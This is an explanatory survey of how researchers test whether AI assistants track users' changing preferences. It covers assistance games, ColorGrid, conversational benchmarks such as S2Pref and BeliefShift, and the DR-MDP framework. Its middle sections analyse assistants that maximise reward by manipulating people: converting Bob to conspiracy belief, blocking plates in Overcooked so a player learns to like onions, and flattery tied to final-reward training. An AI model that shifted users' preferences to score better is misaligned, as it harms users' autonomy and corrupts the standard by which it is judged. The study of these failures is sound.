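# Evaluating how well AI assistants adapt to changing human preferences

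## What it means for an assistant to follow a changing preference

An AI assistant is a program that acts for a person, such as by answering questions, planning trips, editing code or, when it controls a robot, passing tools. To help well, it has to act on the person's preference, meaning what that person wants from it at a given time. Preferences can change halfway through a task or over months, and people often don't mention the change. An assistant tracks a preference when it keeps acting on the current one, even after unannounced changes. Researchers measure tracking in simple cooperative games and in conversations with language models. Much of their vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error.

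*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. A user tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day and asks for gear recommendations. The assistant suggests some gear and stores the fact that the user cycles to work. Months later, the user says they broke a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover, without mentioning the commute. If the user then asks for a commute plan and the assistant suggests a bike route, it has followed an outdated preference, one that the user once had and has since replaced.

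### Four abilities behind one answer

An assistant that suggests a bike route after the user's commuting preference has changed may have failed in any of four ways. It may not have noticed that anything affecting the commute had changed. It may have noticed the change but failed to work out what the user wants instead, such as a bus route or a week at home. It may have worked that out in March and forgotten it by April. Or it may have the right preference on record but fail to act on it. A single pass-or-fail score doesn't show which of these failures occurred.

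Noticing needs a rule for what counts as a change. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026), a test in which models turn conversations into database queries, supplies a strict one. Write $S_{\text{pre}}$ for the set of things the user has committed to before a message and $S_{\text{post}}$ for the set afterwards. The user's intent has drifted exactly when

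$$S_{\text{pre}} \nsubseteq S_{\text{post}},$$

that is, when at least one earlier commitment has gone or given way to another. A customer who wants flights under $300 and then adds that they must leave before noon has only narrowed the request. A customer who raises the limit to $500 has changed it.

An agent can detect a change without learning what changed. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat detection and adaptation as separate steps and build only the detector. It compares the recent scores of a team of learning agents with a stretch of earlier ones and outputs yes or no, without identifying the new task.

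Inference and memory are easier to mix up. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, a test built on six months of simulated conversation, describe a user who likes Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on prefers direct frameworks without ever telling the assistant. An assistant that later answers her in the Socratic style has retrieved her words correctly. Its memory works; the missing piece is the step from the new job to the new taste. Li and colleagues argue that earlier tests could not separate the two faults, because they either held preferences fixed or had the user state the change outright. (Plenty of chief executives enjoy a Socratic argument, of course, and how a test settles the right answer is a problem of its own.)

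An assistant can fail to act correctly on a new preference even when everything else is in place. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) describes one such error in tasks where a model fills in function calls, the structured commands that operate other software. The model picks up the user's new value but puts it in the wrong slot. With this error, a diner who asks to move a booking from six o'clock to eight could get a table for eight people.

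Chao and colleagues used three questions about the same scenario to test separately whether an assistant notices a changed preference and whether it acts on the change. The first is a direct question about whether the user still commutes by bike. The second is a request for a maintenance plan for the daily ride, which assumes the old habit continues, so a good reply has to reject the premise. The third, and the hardest to prepare for, is an ordinary request for a commute plan, with no hint that anything has changed.

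Right answers are ambiguous too, because an assistant that recommends the bus to everybody will pass the commute question without tracking the user's preference. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) presents Drift-Bench++, a test in which simulated users change their minds mid-conversation. The paper separates successes in which the agent drew out all of the user's hidden intent from those in which it did not.

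### Agents, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the agent is whatever learns and acts, and the environment is everything it acts on. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) describe this as a loop in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*. The agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the outcome. The agent then adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, and the loop repeats. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each available action.

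An episode is one run of the task from start to end. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the episode, so training judges an action by the return that follows it:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later rewards count. The reward is the agent's only information about its goal, so if it favors the wrong behavior, the agent learns that behavior.

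Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in one environment. The next state and the rewards depend on all the agents' actions, which makes it harder for each agent to learn the effects of its own. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of two agents that gather resources on a grid and share a single reward. If one agent sees a resource and walks away just as the other picks one up elsewhere, the shared reward rises, and training makes the first agent more likely to walk away from resources.

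Tests of assistance give two agents unequal information. The leader, who stands in for the person, knows the goal. The follower, which is the assistant, has to help the leader but can learn this hidden goal only from the leader's behaviour or words. In the grid game *ColorGrid* (2025), for example, only the leader sees which colour of block currently earns points.

*ColorGrid* trains its agents with Independent PPO. The second half of that name stands for proximal policy optimization, a common method for improving a policy in small steps. The agent acts for a while, and training then compares how each action turned out with how well the agent was doing on average from that situation. The difference is the action's advantage, $A$. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To keep each step small, the method looks at the ratio $\rho$ of an action's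 new probability to its old one, and maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ within $\epsilon$ of 1. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. A successful action that had a probability of 0.30 thus earns credit for rising to 0.36 and none for rising further, which discourages the policy from lurching after one lucky batch of experience.

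"Independent" means that each agent improves its own policy from its own experience and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This means an independent learner cannot always tell a chance event from a partner's experiment, and the usual mathematical guarantees that learning will converge no longer hold. Independent agents may still share a network. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues let theirs share parameters, while *ColorGrid* keeps the leader's and the follower's networks separate.

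### The assistance game

The theory behind the leader and follower is older than these tests. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined what researchers now call the assistance game. Its two players, a human and a robot, receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state $s$, each player's action and a parameter $\theta$ that encodes what the human wants. Only the human observes $\theta$. Because the robot's reward is the human's actual reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so the rules don't have to specify either behaviour. The robot does not adopt the human's desires as its own, so a robot that watches someone make coffee should learn to bring coffee without coming to want any itself.

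The robot starts with a belief, a probability for each possible goal, and revises it as the human acts. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, show the idea in the building game Minecraft: the assistant makes the walls of a house too tall, the person breaks one block off the top, and the assistant takes that as evidence about the whole wall and removes the rest. The revision follows Bayes' rule. After the human takes action $a$ in state $s$,

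$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto P(a \mid s, \theta)\, b_{\text{old}}(\theta),$$

so a goal gains weight in proportion to how well it would have predicted the action.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot stacking blocks into one of two shapes. If the person wants the first shape, only a block at the side helps. If the person wants the second, a block at the side and a block on top are equally good, so the probability that the person places one at the side is 1 under the first goal and 1/2 under the second. After seeing the person place a block at the side, a robot that began at even odds gives the first shape a probability of 2/3. A robot that began with only 1/4 on the first shape moves to 0.4, still favours the second, and may build the wrong shape. These figures assume that the person acts as if alone. A robot that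 expects the person to choose moves partly to be understood can infer more from the same block.

The same arithmetic shows why a changed goal is harder to infer than the original one. By the time the goal changes, a robot that has assisted well will already assign a high probability to the old goal. Suppose it assigns 99% to the old goal and 1% to the new one, and each new action is twice as likely under the new goal as under the old. The new goal becomes the more likely one only after seven such actions in a row. A robot that has ruled out the new goal will never infer it, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. The solution is to have the robot's model include a chance, at every step, that the goal has switched.

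Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the preference parameter $\theta$ as static in the original assistance game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the human's preference change between rounds. In each round, the human acts on their current preference, the assistant sees the action but not the preference and responds, and both receive the same reward. However, the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot influence what the human will want next. This is a large restriction for anyone who wants to apply the model to real people. In Zhang and colleagues' work, by contrast, a question from the agent can prompt simulated users to reconsider their preferences.

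### Two meanings of "non-stationary"

An environment is stationary when the same action in the same situation has the same prospects at any time. Researchers call both changing goals and learning partners "non-stationary", though the two otherwise have little in common.

The task itself can change, for example when red blocks start earning points instead of blue ones. Or the task can stay the same while another agent changes because it is still learning. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this second case with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best reply to an opponent who always plays rock, but the best reply shifts as the opponent learns, even though the rules don't change. When *ColorGrid* compares itself with other environments, it considers only the first kind of change and sets aside instability caused by learning partners.

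Researchers who study changing preferences are interested in changes to the goal. The leader's behavior can also change, because the training method has it learn alongside the follower, and this can make measurements ambiguous. If the follower's score drops, the goal may have switched or the leader may have learned a new behavior. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by freezing the leader's policy while the follower trains. A frozen leader still acts differently when the goal changes, because the goal is an input to its policy.

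The timing of a goal change also matters. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva alter the task once, halfway through a training run of a million steps, to test whether their agents can relearn. In *ColorGrid*, the goal can switch at any step within an episode. A well-trained follower can handle these switches without relearning, using one fixed policy that has some memory and amounts to watching what the leader collects and collecting the same thing. Tracking, in the sense of following a person during a task, is closer to what *ColorGrid* tests.

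### Games and conversations as tests

In a cooperative game, a program sets the goal, so researchers know exactly what it is at every step. They can identify the step at which it changes, measure how long the follower takes to respond, and replay the episode with one setting altered. The agents also start with no knowledge of the world, so any ability to track the goal comes from their training. This lets researchers trace a success or failure to a particular reward or role. Games are well suited to studying help that must arrive within moments. The motivating example in *ColorGrid* is a surgical robot assisting a surgeon who runs into an unexpected complication.

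A drawback of these games is that the leader is usually a program and its goals are colours. *ColorGrid* deliberately leaves out image understanding and motor control, and it has no language. Such games require nothing like the inference from a broken leg to a changed commute, which takes ordinary knowledge about legs and bicycles. People can play the leader, as they did when Laidlaw and colleagues paired human players with their Minecraft assistant, but each player had one fixed building to complete.

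Conversational tests involve language, common sense and long memory, and researchers can run them on the models that people actually use. Their weakness is that real conversations do not come with an answer key recording when or why a preference changed. Li and colleagues therefore use a program that first sets how a user's preferences will change and then generates conversations to match. Zhang and colleagues build on shopping and customer-service tasks that software can execute and check. They add a simulated user, in which fixed rules determine what the user reveals and a language model only puts it into words. In both designs, the answer key is exact for the simulated user, but researchers need data from outside the simulation to find out whether real people change their minds in the same way.

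These tests also can't easily show where an ability came from. A language model has already been trained on human text, so a correct commute plan may reflect tracking or a general habit of caution about injuries. In a game, researchers can vary the follower's training and see whether tracking appears, but with a finished language model they can vary only the conversation.

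## Deciding which preference counts as the right one

To test whether an assistant tracks a person's preferences, an evaluator has to decide which preference counts as correct when they change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Ordering the food is wrong by her original preference but right by her current one. An evaluator could instead ask Alice at the end whether she is happy with how things went, but she may well say yes even if the assistant spent the intervening months talking her out of worrying about her health.

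### A model in which the person can change

Carroll and colleagues formalize the problem as a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process is the formal version of the reinforcement-learning loop, with one fixed reward function. The dynamic version has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\} \rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of states of the outside world, such as what Alice has in her fridge.
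- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states Alice can be in. Each $\theta$ covers everything that affects how she rates an outcome, including her tastes, beliefs and mood.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the assistant.
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each combination of next world state and next cognitive state.
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to one step.

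The assistant's action $a_t$ appears in $T$, so the assistant can change Alice's cognitive state as well as her fridge. Because every $\theta$ can score every step, Alice can have a firm view in January about what the assistant should do in June. If no single policy is best according to every cognitive state she could reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to decide which $\theta$ to use for scoring. This decision doesn't arise in the original assistance game, because $\theta$ is fixed.

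### Two assistants in opposite order

The choice of preference can change which assistant scores higher, as an invented example shows. A listener starts with preference A, for jazz. One assistant plays jazz for two periods, and the listener rates each period 4, for a total of 8. Another assistant spends the first period pushing the listener towards preference B, for techno. The listener still likes jazz and rates that period 0. By the second period the listener has adopted preference B and rates an evening of techno 10. The second assistant's total is therefore 10, but someone who still held preference A would give its two periods a total of 1.

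| Assistant | Scored by the preference held at the time | Scored by starting preference A |
|---|---|---|
| Serves A | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Pushes towards B | 0 + 10 = 10 | 1 |

The pushy assistant scores higher by the first standard but much lower by the second. It also scores higher if we judge both periods by the listener's final preference, unless the first period scores below −2 under preference B.

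The first column is also weak because it adds scores from different frames of mind as if they used the same scale. If techno fans simply give higher scores, and the fair figure is 5 rather than 10, serving A wins by 8 to 5. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether anyone can make such comparisons, even between two stages of one person's life.

### What eight standards reward

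Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, most of which add up $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ over the episode and differ in which $\theta$ they use.

| Objective | Cognitive state that scores step $t$ | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\theta_t$, the one at that step | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | $\theta_H$, the one at the end | Rewards influence even more freely, since earlier objections count for nothing |
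| Initial reward | $\theta_0$, the one at the start | Can lock the person in, and can still reward influence |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the assistant, weighted by probability | Gives up on helping the person improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\theta_t$, with a ban on altering how $\theta$ evolves | Too cautious |
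| Myopic reward | $\theta_t$, looking one step ahead | Ignores delayed harm, and can still reward influence |
| Privileged reward | One state $\theta^*$ that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to pick $\theta^*$, and serving it can still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable state | Often too cautious |

The paper illustrates the fault in real-time reward with Bob, whose assistant can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one +100. Leaving him alone earns 10 a step. Over three steps, exposure totals 100 and leaving him alone totals 30, so the policy that maximizes real-time reward is to convert him. The paper also proves that when a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return from the second to the first, real-time reward will favor causing the change if the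 second state offers a higher average reward in the long run and the assistant plans far enough ahead. Final reward favors converting Bob even in a single-step episode, because the converted Bob scores his own conversion. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual training of chat models, in which raters judge finished replies, and suggest it as one way to understand why such models flatter people.

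Scoring by the initial preference is less safe than it sounds. If Bob starts out as a believer, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one and to pull him back if he loses interest. This scoring can also lead an assistant to move people away from their initial preferences. Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

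Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either. A news feed optimized only for the next click will show clickbait, even though clickbait erodes the reader's trust.

The cautious objectives instead rule out too much. ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, accepts a policy only if every reachable cognitive state rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, and then discards any accepted policy that another improves on. This leaves only the default of not intervening in four of the paper's five worked examples, and the constrained objective leaves only that default in all five. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that inaction always passes ParetoUD. This is slightly overstated, because the second step removes inaction when a better policy is available, but they are right that this will seldom happen with people whose past and present selves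 disagree.

A better formula cannot settle the matter either. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, and whose assistant can nudge her to exercise. She resents the first nudge but is later glad of them all. Her case uses the same numbers as Bob's, so the two problems are mathematically identical, yet many people who object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana.

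A test that scores the assistant against whatever the person wants at each step uses a real-time standard, so an assistant could score well by making the person's preferences easier to follow. Carroll and colleagues give an example from *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. The human player enjoys delivering onions or plates to some degree, and doing either task moves the player's taste halfway towards it. Each dish takes three onions and one plate, so a player who likes onions has more deliveries to enjoy. A robot that maximizes real-time reward therefore has reason to block the plates until the player gives up, delivers onions instead and learns to like them. A robot that serves the initial preference has reason to keep a player who likes plates away from the onions, even when carrying one would raise the team's score. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' model, the sequence of preferences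 is fixed, so the assistant can't raise its score by changing what the person wants.

### Deferring to the present or protecting the past

Medical ethics has long debated a version of this question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a woman who prizes her intellect and writes, while healthy, that nobody should prolong her life if she develops dementia. She then develops it, no longer minds, and enjoys gardening and music. Her doctors have to decide whether to follow her earlier wishes or her current ones.

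One argument for following the patient's current wishes is that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future. Rebecca Dresser concludes from this that there is no use in serving interests the patient no longer has. Seana Shiffrin holds that the ability to steer one's experience by one's own choices deserves protection even in someone whose other abilities have faded. Agnieszka Jaworska adds that a patient who still values something, such as her family, keeps her authority even if she can't work out how to act on that value, because helping with that is the surrogate's job. An AI assistant has a similar job. Current wishes can also reflect what a person has learned. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot built around what its user, Charlie, endorses at the outset. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, following his earlier preference means encouraging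 them even after he might have begun to doubt them.

One argument for following earlier wishes is that some interests outlast a person's awareness of them. Ronald Dworkin separates experiential interests, such as enjoying an afternoon, from critical interests, which concern what a person values. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has an interest in its survival, and others can honor that interest after his death. Dworkin thinks that sparing the woman a life she found degrading likewise serves her most important interests, which she defined when she was able to. People can also form their earlier wishes under better conditions for deciding. Alice presumably made her rule because she expected to be tempted, so an assistant that drops the rule the first time she asks for fries defeats its purpose. Finally, if the assistant brought about the current preference, deferring to that preference lets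 the assistant set the standard by which it is judged.

These arguments may not fully carry over to ordinary users, because the philosophers disagree about people who have lost the capacity to decide. For patients who still have it, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a rough consensus that doctors must defer to their decisions. This supports using current preferences as the default answer key for a healthy adult who wants a different hotel. Alice's case is harder because she is competent now but was also competent when she asked the assistant to refuse her. An answer key could credit a reply that reminds her of the rule and places the order if she confirms, though anyone who takes her earlier request seriously will think this gives in too easily.

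Kanwal and Tran propose judging the whole course of events by the person's final preferences, asking whether someone with those preferences would have wanted it to go differently. On its own, this test would pass any assistant whose manipulation worked, so they also propose limiting how far the assistant may shift the person's preferences or beliefs.

### Things that look like a change of preference

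Before choosing between an old and a new preference, an evaluator has to establish that the preference has changed, because people sometimes give different answers for no lasting reason. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, within about two weeks, answers to the same question changed 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, but their choices alone can't show whether they had settled their views or were tired. A single contrary answer is also weak evidence of a new preference in everyday tasks such as restaurant bookings, though these are very different from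 kidney allocation.

A preference can also depend on context. In *Beyond Static Profiles*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built the S2Pref dataset, which has 10,000 synthetic users. Each user has five stable preferences, which hold everywhere, and five situational ones, which each take two conflicting forms. The users reveal these preferences indirectly, in 150,000 short dialogues. One user wants adventurous outings with friends and safe ones with family. If he plans a climb with friends on Friday and a quiet picnic with family on Sunday, he hasn't changed his mind, and an assistant that replaces the first preference with the second will get his next trip with friends wrong.

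S2Pref has three tasks, which Gao and colleagues ran on 3,000 of the users. In the first, the request makes the context clear, and the model should follow the preference that fits it. Five large models averaged between 3.74 and 4.18 out of 5. In the second, the request leaves the context open. A model earns 5 for asking which context applies, 4 for stating an assumption and acting on it, 3 for silently picking one of the two preferences, and less for violating the user's preferences. Averages fell to between 2.84 and 3.23 because the models silently picked a preference in 69–87% of replies. GLM-4.6 asked most often, in 12% of cases, while GPT-OSS-120B asked in 0.4%. GLM-4.6's rate dropped to 7% when the prompt included dialogues about the user's other situational preferences.

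The third task measures how many turns of dialogue a model needs to work out both forms of a preference. GPT-OSS-120B was the quickest, at about six turns. It was good at learning that a preference depends on context, but it hardly ever checked which context it was in.

GLM-4.6 also wrote the dialogues and graded the answers, and it ranked first on the first two tasks. Gao and colleagues had a second model regrade 1,000 answers, and the two graders came within one point of each other about 90% of the time. But less than half a point separates the best model from the worst on either task, so this check can't rule out that GLM-4.6 scored its own style slightly higher. The finding that models rarely ask clarifying questions is more reliable than the ranking.

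People's choices also change when they learn something new. A diner who stops ordering tuna after reading about mercury may still want a healthy meal, as she did before, and have only changed her beliefs about tuna. Carroll and colleagues think it strange to call this a change in the reward function, and they say much the same of someone who turns down breakfast after just eating one. The assistant should stop suggesting tuna whether the diner's beliefs or her tastes changed. But if she is avoiding mercury, it should also stop suggesting swordfish, which a change of taste might not require.

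The last look-alike is drift, in which the assistant itself shifts the user's views. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tries to separate drift from revision based on evidence. Its test has 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, divided equally among health, politics, personal values and product preferences. Between sessions, a schedule either holds the user's belief steady, introduces evidence, has the user contradict an earlier position, or sets up a conversation in which a model might nudge the user without evidence. Human annotators recorded the user's beliefs after every session as a list of numbers between −1 and 1. The model reads a transcript and estimates the same numbers.

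Four measures compare the estimates with the record. Belief Revision Accuracy covers sessions with new evidence: an exact estimate scores 1 and a repeat of the old belief scores 0. The Contradiction Resolution Rate is the human raters' average score for how well the model acknowledges and reconciles contradictions. The Evidence Sensitivity Index takes the share of evidence sessions in which the model's estimate moves noticeably and subtracts the same share for sessions without evidence. The Drift Coherence Score is supposed to show resistance to drift, with 1 the best result. These are the results when each model also received the five most relevant earlier sessions:

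| Model | Revision accuracy | Drift score | Contradictions | Evidence sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

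Revision accuracy and the drift score mostly rise together in the table, which gives little support to Myakala and colleagues' conclusion that models trade adaptability against stability. The supposed trade-off comes from comparing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Supplying the earlier sessions raised revision accuracy by 0.09 on average but barely changed the drift score, which Myakala and colleagues interpret as a sign that drift is not a memory problem.

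The drift score itself is faulty. Write $\Delta b_t$ for the true change in the user's belief and $\Delta \hat b_t$ for the change in the model's estimate. Over sessions without evidence, the score is

$$1 - \text{average of } \frac{\Delta \hat b_t \cdot \Delta b_t}{\lVert \Delta \hat b_t \rVert\, \lVert \Delta b_t \rVert + \epsilon}.$$

The score counts accurate tracking as drift, because it falls to about 0 when the user's belief changes and the model follows it perfectly. If the belief doesn't change, $\Delta b_t$ is zero and the score is 1, however much the model's estimate changes. A more basic limit is that the models read finished transcripts, so they could not have influenced a user. Measuring drift would require a user who responds to the assistant. The seven models also date from 2024.

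The distinction between revision and drift is still useful, at least for beliefs. Tastes are different, since a person doesn't need evidence to stop liking jazz.

### What to write down before testing

An evaluator who makes these choices after seeing the results can make almost any assistant look good. They belong in the test plan.

1. Which preference scores each step: the one at the start, the current one or the one at the end. The plan should list any exceptions, such as a user who asked in advance to be held to a rule.
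2. The cause of every change in the script, whether that is a new taste, new evidence, a new context or pressure from the assistant. With human participants, the plan also needs a rule for noise, such as counting a change only when the person gives the new answer twice.
3. How long each change lasts. The cyclist with the broken leg probably wants the bike back in the spring, and an assistant that has deleted the old preference will then be wrong again.
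4. Whether the assistant can influence the preference, and what the person would have wanted without it. Influence can be innocent, as when a question in Drift-Bench++ prompts a simulated user to reconsider. If influence is possible, the results should report it separately from the tracking score.
5. What counts as a good reply when nobody could know the current preference. S2Pref ranks asking above stating an assumption, and both above guessing. A surgical robot may not have time to ask.
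6. Whether to add scores from before and after a change. If the two might not share a scale, the evaluator can report them side by side.

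## Choosing an environment in which the goal changes

A game can test tracking only if its goal changes during play and the follower has to discover the change for itself. Few cooperative games meet both conditions. *ColorGrid* does, and its rules are simple enough to rebuild from a description.

### The rules of the grid

The board has 32 × 32 cells, a leader and a follower. Blocks in three colours fill 10% of the cells, or about 102 blocks, 34 of each colour. At every step, each agent moves one cell up, down, left or right. The policy network has an output for each of these moves but none for waiting, so a follower that has too little information to choose a move has to move anyway. The agents can't pass through each other.

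An agent collects a block by stepping onto its cell. One colour is the goal at any time. By default, collecting a goal block earns 1 point and collecting a block of either other colour loses 1 point. Both agents receive the same reward, whichever one collected the block. A new block of the same colour then appears in a random empty cell, so the number of blocks of each colour stays constant. The pair does best when the follower heads for a different goal block from the one the leader is about to take.

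The agents see the board as five grids of zeros and ones. Three grids mark the blocks, one for each colour, and two mark the agents' positions. The leader also receives three numbers that identify the goal colour. When the evaluator hides the goal, the follower gets three zeros instead. The agents can't exchange messages, and the network's inputs don't include the reward, so the follower can't try a colour during an episode and check what it earned. It has to watch the leader instead. A single snapshot shows where the leader is standing but not what it has just picked up, so the follower also needs a memory. *ColorGrid* uses a recurrent layer for this, which carries information from one step to the next.

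An evaluator can alter:

- the size of the board and the share of cells that hold blocks;
- the points for right and wrong blocks;
- the probability that the goal changes at each step;
- whether the follower can see the goal;
- any extra rewards that guide training.

The software also allows several leaders and followers, though the published experiments use one of each. It runs on PettingZoo, a standard library for multi-agent environments. Anyone rebuilding the game will have to settle a few small rules that the paper leaves to the code, such as where the agents start and whether the goal changes before or after they move. A thousand steps take about two seconds on the graphics processors that *ColorGrid* used, so a training run of 80 million steps would take about 44 hours.

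### How often the colour changes

The default probability of a change at each step is

$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{32} = \frac{1}{48} \approx 2.08\%.$$

An event with probability $p$ per step happens every $1/p$ steps on average, so the colour should change about every 48 steps. That is 2.7 times in the 128 steps over which *ColorGrid* adds up the reward.

The paper also reports that the goal switches every 32 steps on average. The two figures are compatible if the game redraws the goal colour with probability 1/32 at each step. A redraw picks from all three colours, so a third of the time it picks the current one again. Redraws then happen every 32 steps on average, and actual changes every 48.

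The paper calls 2.08% the default value of the switching parameter, so it could also be the probability that the code redraws the colour. If so, and if a third of the redraws still have no effect, the colour changes only once every 72 steps on average, or about 1.8 times in 128. It is safest to log every change and report the count, which doesn't depend on what the parameter means.

Either rate gives the follower plenty of time. About one cell in 30 holds a goal block, and on an open board there are $2d(d+1)$ cells within $d$ moves of the leader. The probability that none of them holds a goal block is therefore about

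$$\left(\tfrac{29}{30}\right)^{2d(d+1)},$$

which is 44% for three moves. More often than not, then, the leader has a goal block within three moves, and the average distance is about three and a half. A competent leader will usually reveal a new goal within a few steps, leaving the follower more than 40 steps to act on it.

Much faster changes would make the test meaningless. *ColorGrid* also tried switching probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and even at 0.25 the leader barely has time to reach one block before the goal changes. Yet the reward in these settings differed little from the reward when the goal never changed. *ColorGrid* concludes that the game is hard for reasons other than the switching. The result also suggests that these followers weren't tracking the goal at all, since a follower that tracked it should score much better when it stays the same.

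Because the changes are random, the gaps between them vary widely. At 1/48 per step, about 19% of goals last ten steps or fewer, and about 7% of 128-step episodes contain no change. The advantage is that the follower can't predict when a change will come, since the next step is just as likely to bring one whether the colour has lasted five steps or fifty. *ColorGrid* speculates that the follower might learn roughly when the colour will switch, but with a constant probability it can learn only the average rate. An evaluator who needs the same number of changes in every test episode can schedule them by hand, as long as their timing varies between episodes.

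### How other games compare

Overcooked is probably the best-known cooperative game in this field. In the version from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), two cooks have 400 steps to deliver as many onion soups as they can, with each soup worth 20 points. Both cooks have the same goal, and it never changes. The hard part is dividing up the work and staying out of each other's way, so the score doesn't measure how well a player infers what a partner wants.

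Later versions of Overcooked are more suitable. CoGrid, a software library for building such games, includes layouts based on OvercookedV2 (2025), where the cooks have unequal information and the recipes are random. These layouts could test whether an assistant tracks a changing goal if the recipe changed during an episode and only one cook could see it.

In Goal Cycle, agents earn rewards by visiting identical-looking tiles on a 13 × 13 grid in an order that none of them is told (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020, *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*). With $n$ tiles there are $(n-1)!$ possible orders, so three tiles allow two and four tiles allow six. An agent gains 1 point for a correct tile and loses 1.5 for a wrong one. Newcomers train alongside experts, who don't know the order either but are good at finding it. The successful newcomers learned to wait while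 an expert lost points finding the order, and then to follow it.

This is close to what a follower does in *ColorGrid*, but it isn't assistance, because each agent in Goal Cycle has its own reward and the expert gains nothing from being followed. The order also stays fixed for the whole episode. Anyone who adds mid-episode changes should remove the colour cue, which turns agents from red to blue as they earn rewards and back to red after a mistake. Otherwise, the expert's first error after a change would turn it red, and a newcomer could learn to watch for the colour instead of working out the new order.

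The Coin Game, which *ColorGrid* calls Coingrid, gives both players a secret. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put 12 coins in three colours on an 8 × 8 grid and assigned each player a colour that the other can't see. At the end, both players receive

$$R = n_1^2 + n_2^2 - n_3^2,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the coins that the pair collected in the two players' colours, and $n_3$ counts those in the remaining colour. Three coins in each player's colour and none in the third are worth 18 points, and two stray coins reduce this to 14. Each player therefore has something to infer and something to reveal, unlike a leader and a follower. The colours last for the whole game, which is only 20 moves long. The game may also be too easy: *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning* (2018) reports that even its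 baseline agents far outscored earlier ones, and suspects that they were close to optimal.

In the Multi-Agent Particle Environments, agents move around a continuous plane and have private goals, some of which require another agent to go somewhere. *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) used this design to study how agents invent a language, so the agents can broadcast symbols for a small penalty. That makes it a poor test of whether an agent can infer another's goal from its behaviour, because the other agent can communicate the goal directly.

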